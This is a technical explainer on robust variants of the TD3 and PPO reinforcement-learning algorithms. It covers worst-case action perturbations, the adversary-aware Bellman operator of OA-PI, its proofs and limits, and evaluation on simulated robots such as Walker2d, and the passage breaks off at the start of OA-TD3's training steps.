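# Robust variants of TD3 and PPO: how they are built and compared

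## TD3, PPO and the perturbations a policy may meet

TD3 and PPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms for continuous control, where a controller sets quantities such as motor torques many times a second. Each trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The policy, in practice a neural network, maps what the controller observes to what it does next. A policy that scores well in the simulator can still do badly when a sensor reads a little wrong, a motor delivers slightly less torque than commanded, or the floor has more grip than it had in training. Robust variants of TD3 and PPO change the training so that the policy's score drops less under such disturbances.

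### The decision problem

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r = R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A stochastic policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability, while a deterministic policy $\mu(s)$ outputs a single action. The return is the total reward of an episode. Training maximizes a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which a discount $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Published scores are normally undiscounted returns.

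The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and the policy takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi(s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

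This lets an algorithm learn $Q$ without waiting for an episode to end. The algorithm moves its old estimate towards the sum of one observed reward and its current estimate for the following step. TD3 and PPO are both actor-critic algorithms, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the return those actions will bring.

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, is a useful running example. Its observation has 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. Its action consists of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. At every step the robot receives 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.8, rises above 2.0 or tilts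 by more than one radian. A robot that stood still would therefore score about 1,000 points, which is a useful reference point for the scores reported later.

### TD3

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, built TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) to correct a flaw in an earlier algorithm, DDPG, whose critic overestimated returns. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Some of those ratings are too high by chance, and the Bellman update carries the error into the estimates for earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues compared DDPG's estimates with measured returns on two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper, and found a clear upward bias.

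TD3 keeps one actor $\mu$ and two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. It also keeps a slow-moving copy of each network, the target networks $\mu'$, $Q_1'$ and $Q_2'$, so that the critics have a steady quantity to aim at. One round of training runs like this:

1. The agent takes the action $\mu(s)$ plus a little random noise for exploration, and stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer (100 in the original experiments).
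3. For each transition it computes the next action from the target actor and blurs it with clipped noise: $\tilde a = \mu'(s') + n$, where $n \sim \text{clip}(\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma), -c, c)$, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$.
4. It forms a single target from the smaller of the two critics' estimates, and moves both critics towards it by least squares:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i'(s', \tilde a)$$

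5. Every second round, it moves the actor's weights $\theta$ uphill on the first critic, and shifts the target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

The actor's step uses the deterministic policy gradient, averaged over the batch:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q_1(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu(s)\Big]$$

The first factor is how the critic's estimate changes with the action, and the second is how the action changes with the actor's weights. The actor learns only from the critic's gradient with respect to the action, not directly from the reward, so errors in the critic badly affect its training. Most of TD3's mechanisms are there to limit these errors.

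Taking the smaller of two estimates can push values too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because policy updates steer the actor away from underestimated actions, so the error tends not to spread, whereas they favor overestimated actions and spread the error. A deterministic actor can also settle on a narrow peak in the critic's value estimates that exists only because the network fits badly there. Adding noise to the target action flattens the peak by averaging over nearby actions. The delay in step 5 gives the critics time to reduce their error before the actor is updated.

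TD3 is off-policy: it learns from stored transitions that older versions of the policy produced, as well as from new ones.

### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) starts from a different problem. A policy-gradient method collects experience with the current policy, works out which actions went better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. Collecting experience is slow, so ideally each batch would be used for many gradient steps. But the batch reflects the behavior of the policy that collected it. After many steps, the policy has changed so much that the batch no longer reflects its behavior, and performance often collapses.

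PPO's actor outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the agent samples from that distribution. Its critic estimates $V(s)$, the value of a state. An iteration has these steps:

1. Run the current policy, call it $\pi_{\text{old}}$, for $T$ steps (2,048 in the robotics experiments).
2. For every step, compute how much better things went than the critic predicted, $e_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and combine these one-step errors into an advantage estimate:

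$$\hat A_t = e_t + (\gamma\lambda)\, e_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t-1} e_{T-1}$$

3. As the weights $\theta$ change, track how much more or less likely each recorded action has become: $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$.
4. Maximize the clipped objective over several passes through the batch (ten, in minibatches of 64), and fit the critic on the same data:

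$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

5. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

The sum in step 2 is called generalized advantage estimation. Its parameter $\lambda$, 0.95 in these experiments, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards over several steps rather than on the critic. (The original paper mistakenly prints the last exponent as $T-t+1$.) Schulman and colleagues write the clip range as $\epsilon$. It is $\kappa$ here because robustness papers use $\epsilon$ for the strength of a perturbation.

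With the clip set at $\kappa = 0.2$, the objective for an action with a positive advantage rises as the action becomes more likely, up to 1.2 times its old probability, and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, making the action less likely raises the objective only until its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. The clip does not limit how much the objective falls when the probability moves in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no clip or penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1.

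PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data the current policy has just collected. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms and notes that its training loop accepts any surrogate objective in place of the clipped one. Robust variants can therefore add a term to the actor's objective without changing the loop.

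Papers disagree on whether TD3 or PPO scores higher without perturbations. On Walker2d, Fujimoto and colleagues reported 4,683 for TD3 and 3,318 for PPO. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, reported 3,953 for standard TD3 and 4,324 for standard PPO. The papers used different code and scoring. Fujimoto and colleagues took the best average reached during a million steps, while Nie and colleagues trained PPO for two million steps on most tasks. A gap of several hundred points between baselines from different papers therefore means little.

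### Where the two algorithms differ

The first difference between TD3 and PPO that matters for robustness is the data they train on. TD3 recomputes its targets from stored transitions, so a robust variant can put a worse next action into the target without taking extra steps in the environment. But if the disturbance acts during data collection, the buffer fills with the effects of attacks on policies that have since changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, report that naively putting adversarially altered states into the replay buffer made training unstable in most environments or gave little protection against strong attacks. PPO collects every batch with the current policy under the current disturbance, but it is less sample-efficient, meaning that it needs more environment steps to reach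 a given return.

The two algorithms also differ in their critics. TD3's critic, $Q(s,a)$, takes the action as an input, so one can estimate how much a slightly different torque would reduce the return and follow the gradient towards the most damaging one. PPO's critic, $V(s)$, takes only the state, so it cannot be used this way. To search for harmful actions against a PPO policy, one must first train a separate Q-function, as Nie and colleagues did for each PPO policy they tested.

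The actors also differ, since TD3's outputs a single action and PPO's outputs a distribution over actions. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any given stochastic one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when an adversary controls what the agent observes. In their three-state example, the adversary always shows the agent the wrong state. The policy that is best without the adversary then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because it doesn't use the observation. This result doesn't show that PPO policies withstand bad sensors better than TD3 policies do, because the proof covers constructed examples and a Gaussian actor with a small spread is close to deterministic.

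Robust versions of PPO have received more attention than robust versions of TD3. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, uses PPO, TRPO (PPO's predecessor) and SAC (off-policy, like TD3) as the standard base algorithms for training with live interaction. It includes TD3 only in a version for learning from fixed datasets.

### Observation, action, dynamics

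*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark suite, models disturbances as separate modules in the loop between agent and environment. One module changes what the agent observes, another changes the agent's action before it reaches the environment, and another changes the environment itself.

A perturbed observation makes the policy act on a false state. Suppose a robot stands straight but its tilt sensor reads a few degrees forward. The policy corrects for the lean, and because the robot is actually upright, it starts to topple backwards. Zhang and colleagues write the false state as $\nu(s)$ and require it to lie in a set $B(s)$ of states near the true state $s$, such as all states within the sensor's error.

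An action perturbation $\delta$ leaves the sensor readings correct, and the policy picks the right torques $a$, but the joints receive $a + \delta$. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, give the physical example of motors that do not deliver exactly what the controller specified.

A perturbation of the dynamics leaves both signals accurate but changes what a given torque does. The transition law $P$ changes because of wind, or because a physical parameter $\phi$, such as mass or friction, differs from its value in training. For example, according to the Farama Foundation, versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. A policy trained on version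 4 and run on version 5 therefore faces different dynamics, although nobody intended the change as a test. One common way to prepare a policy for such changes is domain randomization, which trains it across randomly drawn physical parameters without an adversary.

These kinds of perturbation overlap a little. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes use action perturbations to stand in for dynamics they have not modelled. The substitution is rough, because errors in the torques reach the body only through its joints, while a slippery floor acts at the feet. Chen and colleagues add delays in the control loop, altered rewards and changed visual appearance to the list, and caution that robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to another.

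Glossop and colleagues compared disturbances to actions, observations and dynamics on a cart that balances a pole, using PPO, SAC and two algorithms designed for robustness. All four coped best with disturbed actions, although a brief spike in the observations also barely affected them. This ranking is loose because the disturbances to the cart are in newtons and those to the sensors are in metres and radians, so there is no neutral way to match their sizes. The disturbances also followed fixed patterns, such as white noise, steps and sawtooth waves, and were not chosen to do harm.

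### The best policy against the worst perturbation

Much of the robustness literature does assume that something picks them to do harm. The adversary is whatever chooses the perturbation so as to lower the policy's return. For action perturbations, the objective that Nie and colleagues adopt amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\, a_t + \delta_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t),\quad \delta_t \sim \nu(s_t),\quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

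This is a maximin problem. The solution is the policy with the highest return against its own worst-case adversary $\nu$. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the adversary responds to the policy. The same form applies to the other perturbation sites. For observations, the adversary picks a false state from $B(s)$, and for dynamics, the minimum is over a set of transition laws.

The perturbation strength $\epsilon$ is the largest change the adversary may make to any coordinate at one step. Nie and colleagues use 0.2 for Walker2d, so the adversary can shift all six torques at once, each by up to a tenth of its full range, a thousand times per episode. A robustness claim is meaningless without a stated $\epsilon$, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning at $\epsilon = 0$, while at a large enough $\epsilon$ the adversary controls the robot and the policy has little effect.

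Maximin optimizes a policy against the worst adversary in an allowed set of disturbances. If the policy achieves a certain expected return against that adversary, it achieves at least that return against every other disturbance in the set, including those nobody thought to simulate. There is no guarantee outside the set. Maximin may also reduce ordinary performance, because it prepares the policy for worst cases that real disturbances, such as a worn gearbox, seldom produce.

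Finding the worst perturbation exactly is rarely possible when the critic is a neural network, and the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to find small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. Against a policy's actions, PGD takes small steps in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate, and clips the result back into the allowed range after each step:

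$$\delta^{k+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\delta^k - \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, Q(s, a + \delta^k)\big),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\Big)$$

Nie and colleagues take 15 to 20 such steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, which would raise the estimate.) PGD can stop at a bad perturbation that is not the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and kept reaching similar losses. This is reassuring for image classifiers but weaker evidence about critics. A critic's estimates can also be wrong, in which case the search finds the action the critic underrates most.

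The nominal return of a policy is the total reward it earns when nothing is perturbed. Its robust return is the total it earns under a stated perturbation or attack, and "stated" matters, as these results from Nie and colleagues for standard, undefended policies on Walker2d show:

| Perturbation of the action | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal return) | 3,953 | 4,324 |
| Random, anywhere within the allowed range | 3,925 | 4,283 |
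| Random sign, always at full strength | 3,581 | 3,992 |
| Chosen to minimize an ordinary Q-function | 1,938 | 2,511 |
| Chosen to minimize a worst-case critic | 740 | 1,319 |

The worst-case critic in the last row is trained to estimate the return when the adversary acts as harmfully as it can at every future step. Within the same limit of 0.2, random perturbations reduce either policy's return by about 1%, while the strongest attack reduces TD3's by 81% and PPO's by 69%. Testing only with random noise would therefore have made both policies look robust. TD3's return of 740 is less than the robot would earn by standing still for the whole episode, so in many episodes it must be falling over early or being driven backwards. The returns in the last row are only upper limits on the worst-case return, since a better attack could lower them further. PPO's apparent lead of 579 points under that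 attack doesn't mean much, because the reported errors are ±281 for TD3 and ±425 for PPO.

### TD3's own noise and pessimism

These results may seem odd because TD3 appears to have a built-in defence. It adds noise to the action in its target and takes the lower of two value estimates.

TD3 takes the minimum of two critics' estimates for the same action in case one critic overestimates its value, whereas the adversary takes the minimum over different actions, based on what would happen if the robot's joints received them. If both critics were perfectly accurate, they would agree, so TD3's minimum would change nothing and the policy could be as fragile as before. Fujimoto and colleagues removed each component in turn. Without the minimum, average return over the last evaluations fell from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d and from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant. Without the smoothing noise,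 it fell less, to 4,034 and 4,155 respectively. These are nominal returns, measured in unmodified environments without noise at evaluation. They are good evidence that the components correct estimation error.

There is somewhat more reason to think that the smoothing noise makes a policy robust. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that smoothing gives higher value to "actions resistant to perturbations" and could help in random environments where failure is possible. An actor trained on a smoothed critic may learn to avoid actions that a small change would turn into failures. But smoothing averages over random noise, whereas an adversary chooses its perturbations. Nie and colleagues trained their standard TD3 with the usual smoothing noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped at 0.5, so the attack at 0.2 stayed within the region over which the critic was already averaging. It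 still removed four fifths of the return. With six joints there are 64 combinations of full-strength pushes, and if only a few of them topple the robot, they barely change the average. The results under random noise do not show that smoothing helps either, because PPO does not use it and lost just as little.

PPO's terms can be misread in a similar way. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a "pessimistic bound", where the pessimism concerns how far a policy update can be trusted on old data. They also want an algorithm to be robust, by which they mean that it succeeds on a variety of problems without retuning.

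## Evaluating a policy against its worst adversary

The strongest attack on the Walker2d policies used a worst-case critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, to search for the most harmful perturbation at every step. Nie and colleagues also train such a critic while the policy is learning, in a method they call optimal adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI). OA-PI alternates between estimating the current policy's return against its worst adversary and updating the policy to increase that estimate.

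One way to estimate how a policy performs against its worst adversary is to train that adversary. While the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. It observes the same states as the agent, its action is the perturbation $\delta$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used to search for its best strategy, but the search requires additional environment steps, and its result becomes outdated whenever the policy changes. OA-PI instead obtains the estimate by changing the Bellman equation.

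### A minimum inside the target

The adversary-aware Bellman operator is a rule that turns one estimate of $Q_{\text{adv}}$ into the next:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q_{\text{adv}})(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

The minimum is the only new part of the operator. At the next state $s'$, the policy outputs an action $a'$, and the operator adds the allowed $\delta$ that minimizes the expected estimate. The $a$ on the left is the action that the motors actually execute, so it needs no perturbation. The worst-case value of a state is also a minimum over $\delta$: $V_{\text{adv}}(s) = \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}[Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)]$.

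The adversary plans ahead because the minimum is taken over $Q_{\text{adv}}$, which already includes the minima at later steps. A push that barely lowers the immediate reward but leaves the robot badly placed for the next push therefore gets a low value. The operator is Q-learning for the adversary with the signs reversed. The adversary has no network of its own, since a search over $\delta$ chooses each push.

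The operator needs no attacked episodes, because the reward and next state depend only on the executed action, whoever chose it. A stored transition with a torque of 0.6 shows what happens when the policy outputs 0.6 without interference, and also when it outputs 0.8 and the adversary subtracts 0.2. On Walker2d, however, Nie and colleagues train their TD3 version with exploration noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. A full-strength attack shifts all six joints by two standard deviations at once, so fresh data will contain almost no such actions. Transitions from older policies help a little, but much of the critic's estimate for strong attacks is extrapolation.

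### A motor with a circuit breaker

To illustrate the operator, suppose there is one state and the action is a number between 0 and 1, like the power setting of a motor. The reward equals the executed action. An executed action of 0.9 or more still gives its reward but then ends the episode. The discount is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

A policy that always chooses 0.8 has a nominal value of $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. Its worst adversary adds 0.1 at the first step. The motor executes 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, and the episode ends, so the worst-case value is 0.9. This perturbation is only half the allowed size, and it raises the immediate reward. An adversary that minimized only the next reward would subtract 0.2 at every step, which would reduce the policy's value only to 6.

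A policy that always chooses 0.65 earns 6.5 without an adversary. The adversary can raise the action to at most 0.85, which doesn't trip the breaker, so its most harmful attack is to subtract 0.2 at every step. The policy then earns $0.45/(1-0.9) = 4.5$.

Applying the operator repeatedly produces these numbers without any prior knowledge of the breaker. For the policy that chooses 0.8, the estimates start at zero everywhere. After one round, the critic's estimates include only the immediate rewards, so the most harmful push appears to be −0.2 and the estimated worst-case value is 0.6. In the second round, staying in the episode is worth another $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. A push of −0.2 would now leave the agent with 1.14, while a push of +0.1 trips the breaker and leaves it with 0.9. The worst-case push therefore switches to +0.1 and stays there. For the policy that chooses 0.65, the estimates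 climb slowly through 0.45, 0.86 and 1.22 towards 4.5.

### Why the estimates settle

Nie and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together. They model the proof on one by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, whose similar operator handles perturbed observations and, as an appendix there notes, extends easily to action attacks. It goes as follows:

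1. Take any two estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them over all states and actions.
2. Apply the operator to both and subtract. The reward cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times the average, over next states, of the difference between two minima.
3. Two functions that never differ by more than $D$ have minima that differ by at most $D$. At the point where the second function is lowest, the first is at most $D$ higher, so its own minimum is at most $D$ higher too. The same holds the other way round.
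4. Averaging over actions and next states cannot produce a difference larger than the largest one. The new estimates therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$.

Each application of the operator multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the operator has one fixed point, and repeated applications converge to it from any starting estimate. In the motor example, the error for the policy that chooses 0.65 falls from 4.5 to 4.05 to 3.65, a factor of exactly 0.9 each time. At the more usual discount of 0.99, it takes about 460 applications to guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its initial size.

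The proof then has to show that this fixed point is the return under the worst adversary. Expanding the equation step by step gives a sum of discounted rewards with a separate minimum at every future step. This equals the minimum over whole strategies only because the adversary's limit applies to each step independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the general condition rectangularity (roughly, what the adversary does in one state doesn't restrict what it may do in another) and points out that without it the fixed point can differ from the true worst-case value. The per-step limit $\epsilon$ satisfies the condition, but many real faults don't. For example, a worn motor is weak by about the same amount all day, and can't be weak at one step and too strong at the next. For such a fault, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ gives a lower bound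 on the return, possibly a very low one.

### Improving the policy

Once $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is known for a policy $\pi$, it can vouch for a different policy $\pi'$. The policy improvement theorem of Nie and colleagues states that if

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(s)}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{adv}}(s, a+\delta)\big] \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_{\text{adv}}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

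then $V^{\pi'}_{\text{adv}}(s) \ge V^{\pi}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ for every state as well. The condition concerns a single step. It asks whether following $\pi'$ once, under attack, and then going back to $\pi$ would be at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout.

The proof applies the condition repeatedly. Following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards does not lower the value. The remaining value is again the value of $\pi$, at the next state, so following $\pi'$ for a second step does not lower it either. After $n$ such substitutions, only the rewards beyond step $n$ still depend on $\pi$, and the discount $\gamma^n$ makes them negligible as $n$ grows.

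At every state, the improvement step picks the action distribution that maximizes the left-hand side of the condition. The old policy was one of the candidates, so the condition holds and the worst-case value never falls.

In the motor example, suppose the current policy always chooses 0.8, with a worst-case value of 0.9. Under attack, choosing 0.65 for one step and then returning to 0.8 is worth at least $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.26$. This is more than 0.9, so the theorem guarantees that always choosing 0.65 has a worst-case value of at least 0.9. The actual value is 4.5, so the one-step check can show that a change improves the policy while greatly understating the size of the improvement.

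### The weight omega

Few people would want a robot that prepares only for sabotage. Nie and colleagues therefore give the actor a mixed objective, in which the weight $\omega$ is the share given to nominal return and $1-\omega$ goes to the worst-case critic. For their TD3 version, with a deterministic policy $\mu$, it is

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\omega\, Q(s,\mu(s)) + (1-\omega)\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\mu(s)+\delta^*)\Big],$$

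where $Q$ is the ordinary critic and $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that minimizes $Q_{\text{adv}}$. The two motor policies score as follows:

| Weight $\omega$ | Always 0.8 | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst case only) | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.74 | 5.30 |
| 0.6 | 5.16 | 5.70 |
| 0.8 | 6.58 | 6.10 |
| 1 (nominal only) | 8.00 | 6.50 |

The cautious policy's score is $4.5 + 2\omega$, and the other policy's is $0.9 + 7.1\omega$. The two are equal at $\omega = 3.6/5.1$, or about 0.71, and the cautious policy scores higher below that value.

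Raising the weight $\omega$ can switch the best action from a cautious one to a risky one, with no compromise in between. If the agent can choose any constant action, the best one for low $\omega$ is just under 0.7, the highest setting at which the adversary cannot trip the breaker. At an $\omega$ of about 0.67, the best action jumps to just under 0.9, where the slightest upward push ends the episode.

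Nie and colleagues tune $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. When they varied it for TD3 on Walker2d and HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), 0.6 did better under weak random perturbations and 0.4 did better under their strongest attack, as one would expect.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume that the algorithm finds the true minimum over $\delta$, but in practice it uses PGD, which can miss it. In the motor example, suppose the policy always chooses 0.8 and the search starts at $\delta = 0$. Below the breaker's threshold of 0.9, a smaller executed action always has a lower value, so PGD moves to $\delta = -0.2$ and never tests actions above the threshold. If every target uses that result, the critic converges to a worst-case value of 6 when the true value is 0.9, and the fragile policy looks more robust than the one that chooses 0.65. A neural critic would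 smooth out the sudden drop in value at the threshold, and starting the search from several random points would help. But whenever the search misses the minimum, it makes the policy look safer than it is.

They also assume that the improvement step finds the best action distribution at every state. A gradient step makes only a small change, and it raises an average over a batch, so the policy can get worse at some states. In the motor example, every constant action from 0.7 up to the breaker also has the same worst-case value, 0.9, so the worst-case critic has no slope there to move the actor back towards 0.65, while the nominal critic's slope moves the actor towards the breaker. The cliff is artificially sharp, though Walker2D also ends an episode as soon as the torso drops below a set height.

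The contraction proof also assumes exact updates to every state and action, whereas a neural network fits a batch by least squares, which changes its estimates elsewhere too. Li and colleagues point out that the robust operator contracts the largest error while a least-squares fit controls the average squared error, so the two steps together may not be a contraction. Repeated updates can diverge even with a linear value function. One guarantee they cite requires that the adversary make no transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as it is under a reference model, which is about 1% more likely at a discount of 0.99. In a deterministic simulator, any push that changes the next state violates this condition. OA-PI need not diverge in practice, and the learning curves of Nie and colleagues show no sign that it does, but the contraction theorem doesn't explain why.

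No theorem in the paper covers the mixture with $\omega$. The improvement guarantee applies only to the worst-case value, which the mixed objective can lower. At $\omega = 0.8$, switching from 0.65 to 0.8 raises the mixed score from 6.10 to 6.58 but lowers the worst-case value from 4.5 to 0.9. The mixture describes an agent whose adversary is either absent for the whole episode, with probability $\omega$, or present at every step, so it is not simply another MDP with a milder adversary. The best response may be to watch for signs of interference and adapt, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot do.

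### Who moves first

The operator's adversary chooses $\delta$ after seeing the state but before the policy samples its action, so it must use the same perturbation for every action the policy might sample. The PPO version of OA-PI instead computes a separate $\delta^*$ for each sampled action when it updates the actor. This adversary is stronger because it can adapt the perturbation to the sampled action.

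A policy's whole value can depend on whether the adversary chooses its perturbation $\delta$ before or after the agent's action is sampled. Suppose the agent acts once, its action must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero. The agent picks −0.1 or 0.1 by a coin toss. If the adversary chooses first, every allowed $\delta$ leaves an expected reward of 0.1, since it hurts one outcome as much as it helps the other. If the adversary chooses second, it can cancel the action each time, and the reward is zero. The adversary in the PPO version chooses second, so the agent gains nothing from being unpredictable, and the theorems describe a weaker adversary than the one the PPO actor trains against. For a deterministic policy such as TD3's, the two adversaries are the same.

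The order of moves is also a problem in the paper's last theorem, which states that OA-PI converges to the optimal policy. In the appendix proof, Nie and colleagues start from a policy that has stopped improving and write its value as $\max_a \min_\delta Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)$. In the next line they change this to $\min_\delta \max_a Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)$ and call the result the Bellman optimality equation of the adversarial problem.

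That exchange does not hold in general. With the maximum outside, the agent commits to an action and the adversary responds, whereas with the minimum outside, the agent knows the push before it acts and can cancel it by asking for $x - \delta$ when it wants to execute $x$. Except near the limits of the action range, the adversary then has no effect, and the equation is the ordinary optimality equation for an undisturbed robot. In the motor example, an agent that commits to one action can get a worst-case value of almost 5. With the order reversed, the equation gives 8, because an agent that knows a push of −0.2 is coming asks for full power.

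Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had already examined this question for a closely related problem, where the executed action is a weighted average of the agent's and the adversary's. They prove that swapping the maximum and the minimum can change the result when both sides play deterministic strategies, and that the best policy may have to be random. The swap is valid if both sides may randomize and if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. The proof by Nie and colleagues takes its maximum over single actions and its minimum over single perturbations, which is the deterministic case, where the swap can fail.

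The theorem still holds because its proof doesn't use the exchange, and neither do the proofs of the contraction and improvement theorems. The maxima of two functions, like their minima, differ by at most the largest difference between the functions, so the operator with the maximum on the outside is also a contraction. Tessler and colleagues prove this for their game. The value of a policy that has stopped improving satisfies the operator's fixed-point equation, whose only solution is the best worst-case value. For a deterministic actor, though, "optimal" can only mean the best deterministic policy. In the coin-toss example, that policy earns 0 and the random one earns 0.1.

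### Five tests

Nie and colleagues run every trained policy under the five conditions already listed for Walker2d, all with the same limit $\epsilon$. The table below names the conditions, and its last two columns give the values of the two motor policies under each.

| Test | Perturbation added at each step | Always 0.8 | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | 8.00 | 6.50 |
| Random | Uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | 2.46 | 6.50 |
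| Biggest | Either $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$, at random | 1.45 | 6.50 |
| Min-Q | Whatever minimizes an ordinary critic, $Q(s,a+\delta)$ | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Min-OA-Q | Whatever minimizes a worst-case critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)$ | 0.90 | 4.50 |

Random noise is enough to expose the fragile motor policy, whereas on Walker2d it reduced the return of standard policies by only about 1%. The number of joints probably explains much of the difference. With one motor, a quarter of all random perturbations trip the breaker. If an accident required an equally strong push in the right direction on each of six joints at once, random noise would cause one at about one step in 4,096.

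Min-Q and Min-OA-Q agree in the motor example because one push does all the damage, but they differ when the damage takes several pushes. Min-Q uses an ordinary critic, which estimates future return as if the adversary will stop after the current step. If a robot can recover from one stumble but not from two in a row, this critic rates the first push as nearly harmless, and the Min-Q attack may never begin the sequence. On the four-legged Ant, standard TD3 has a nominal return of 5,548, which falls to 3,435 under Min-Q and 719 under Min-OA-Q. For standard PPO on the one-legged Hopper, the returns under Min-Q and Min-OA-Q are 1,551 and 1,473, a difference well within the reported errors. Perhaps one bad push is usually enough to topple a robot with one leg.

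Min-Q and Min-OA-Q both use a critic trained for the policy under test. To train the Min-OA-Q critic, Nie and colleagues run the attack in the environment and record the results. Its training data therefore includes the effects of strong perturbations, which the critic used in training mostly has to extrapolate. Min-OA-Q also uses 30 PGD steps instead of 15 to 20. It lowered returns more than Min-Q did for every policy they tested on Ant, Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. However, it is still PGD on a learned critic, and none of the five tests compares it with an adversary that has its own policy network.

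## Adding a worst-case critic to TD3

OA-TD3 applies OA-PI to TD3. It keeps TD3's actor, replay buffer and two ordinary critics, and adds the worst-case critic $Q_{\text{adv}}$ as a third. The actor then has two objectives, which can require opposite changes to its weights, so Nie and colleagues add a rule for combining them.

### One round of training

1. The agent executes $\mu(s)$ plus exploration noise, with no adversary acting, and stores $(s,a,r,s',d)$. The flag $d$ is 1 if the episode ended at this step and 0 otherwise.
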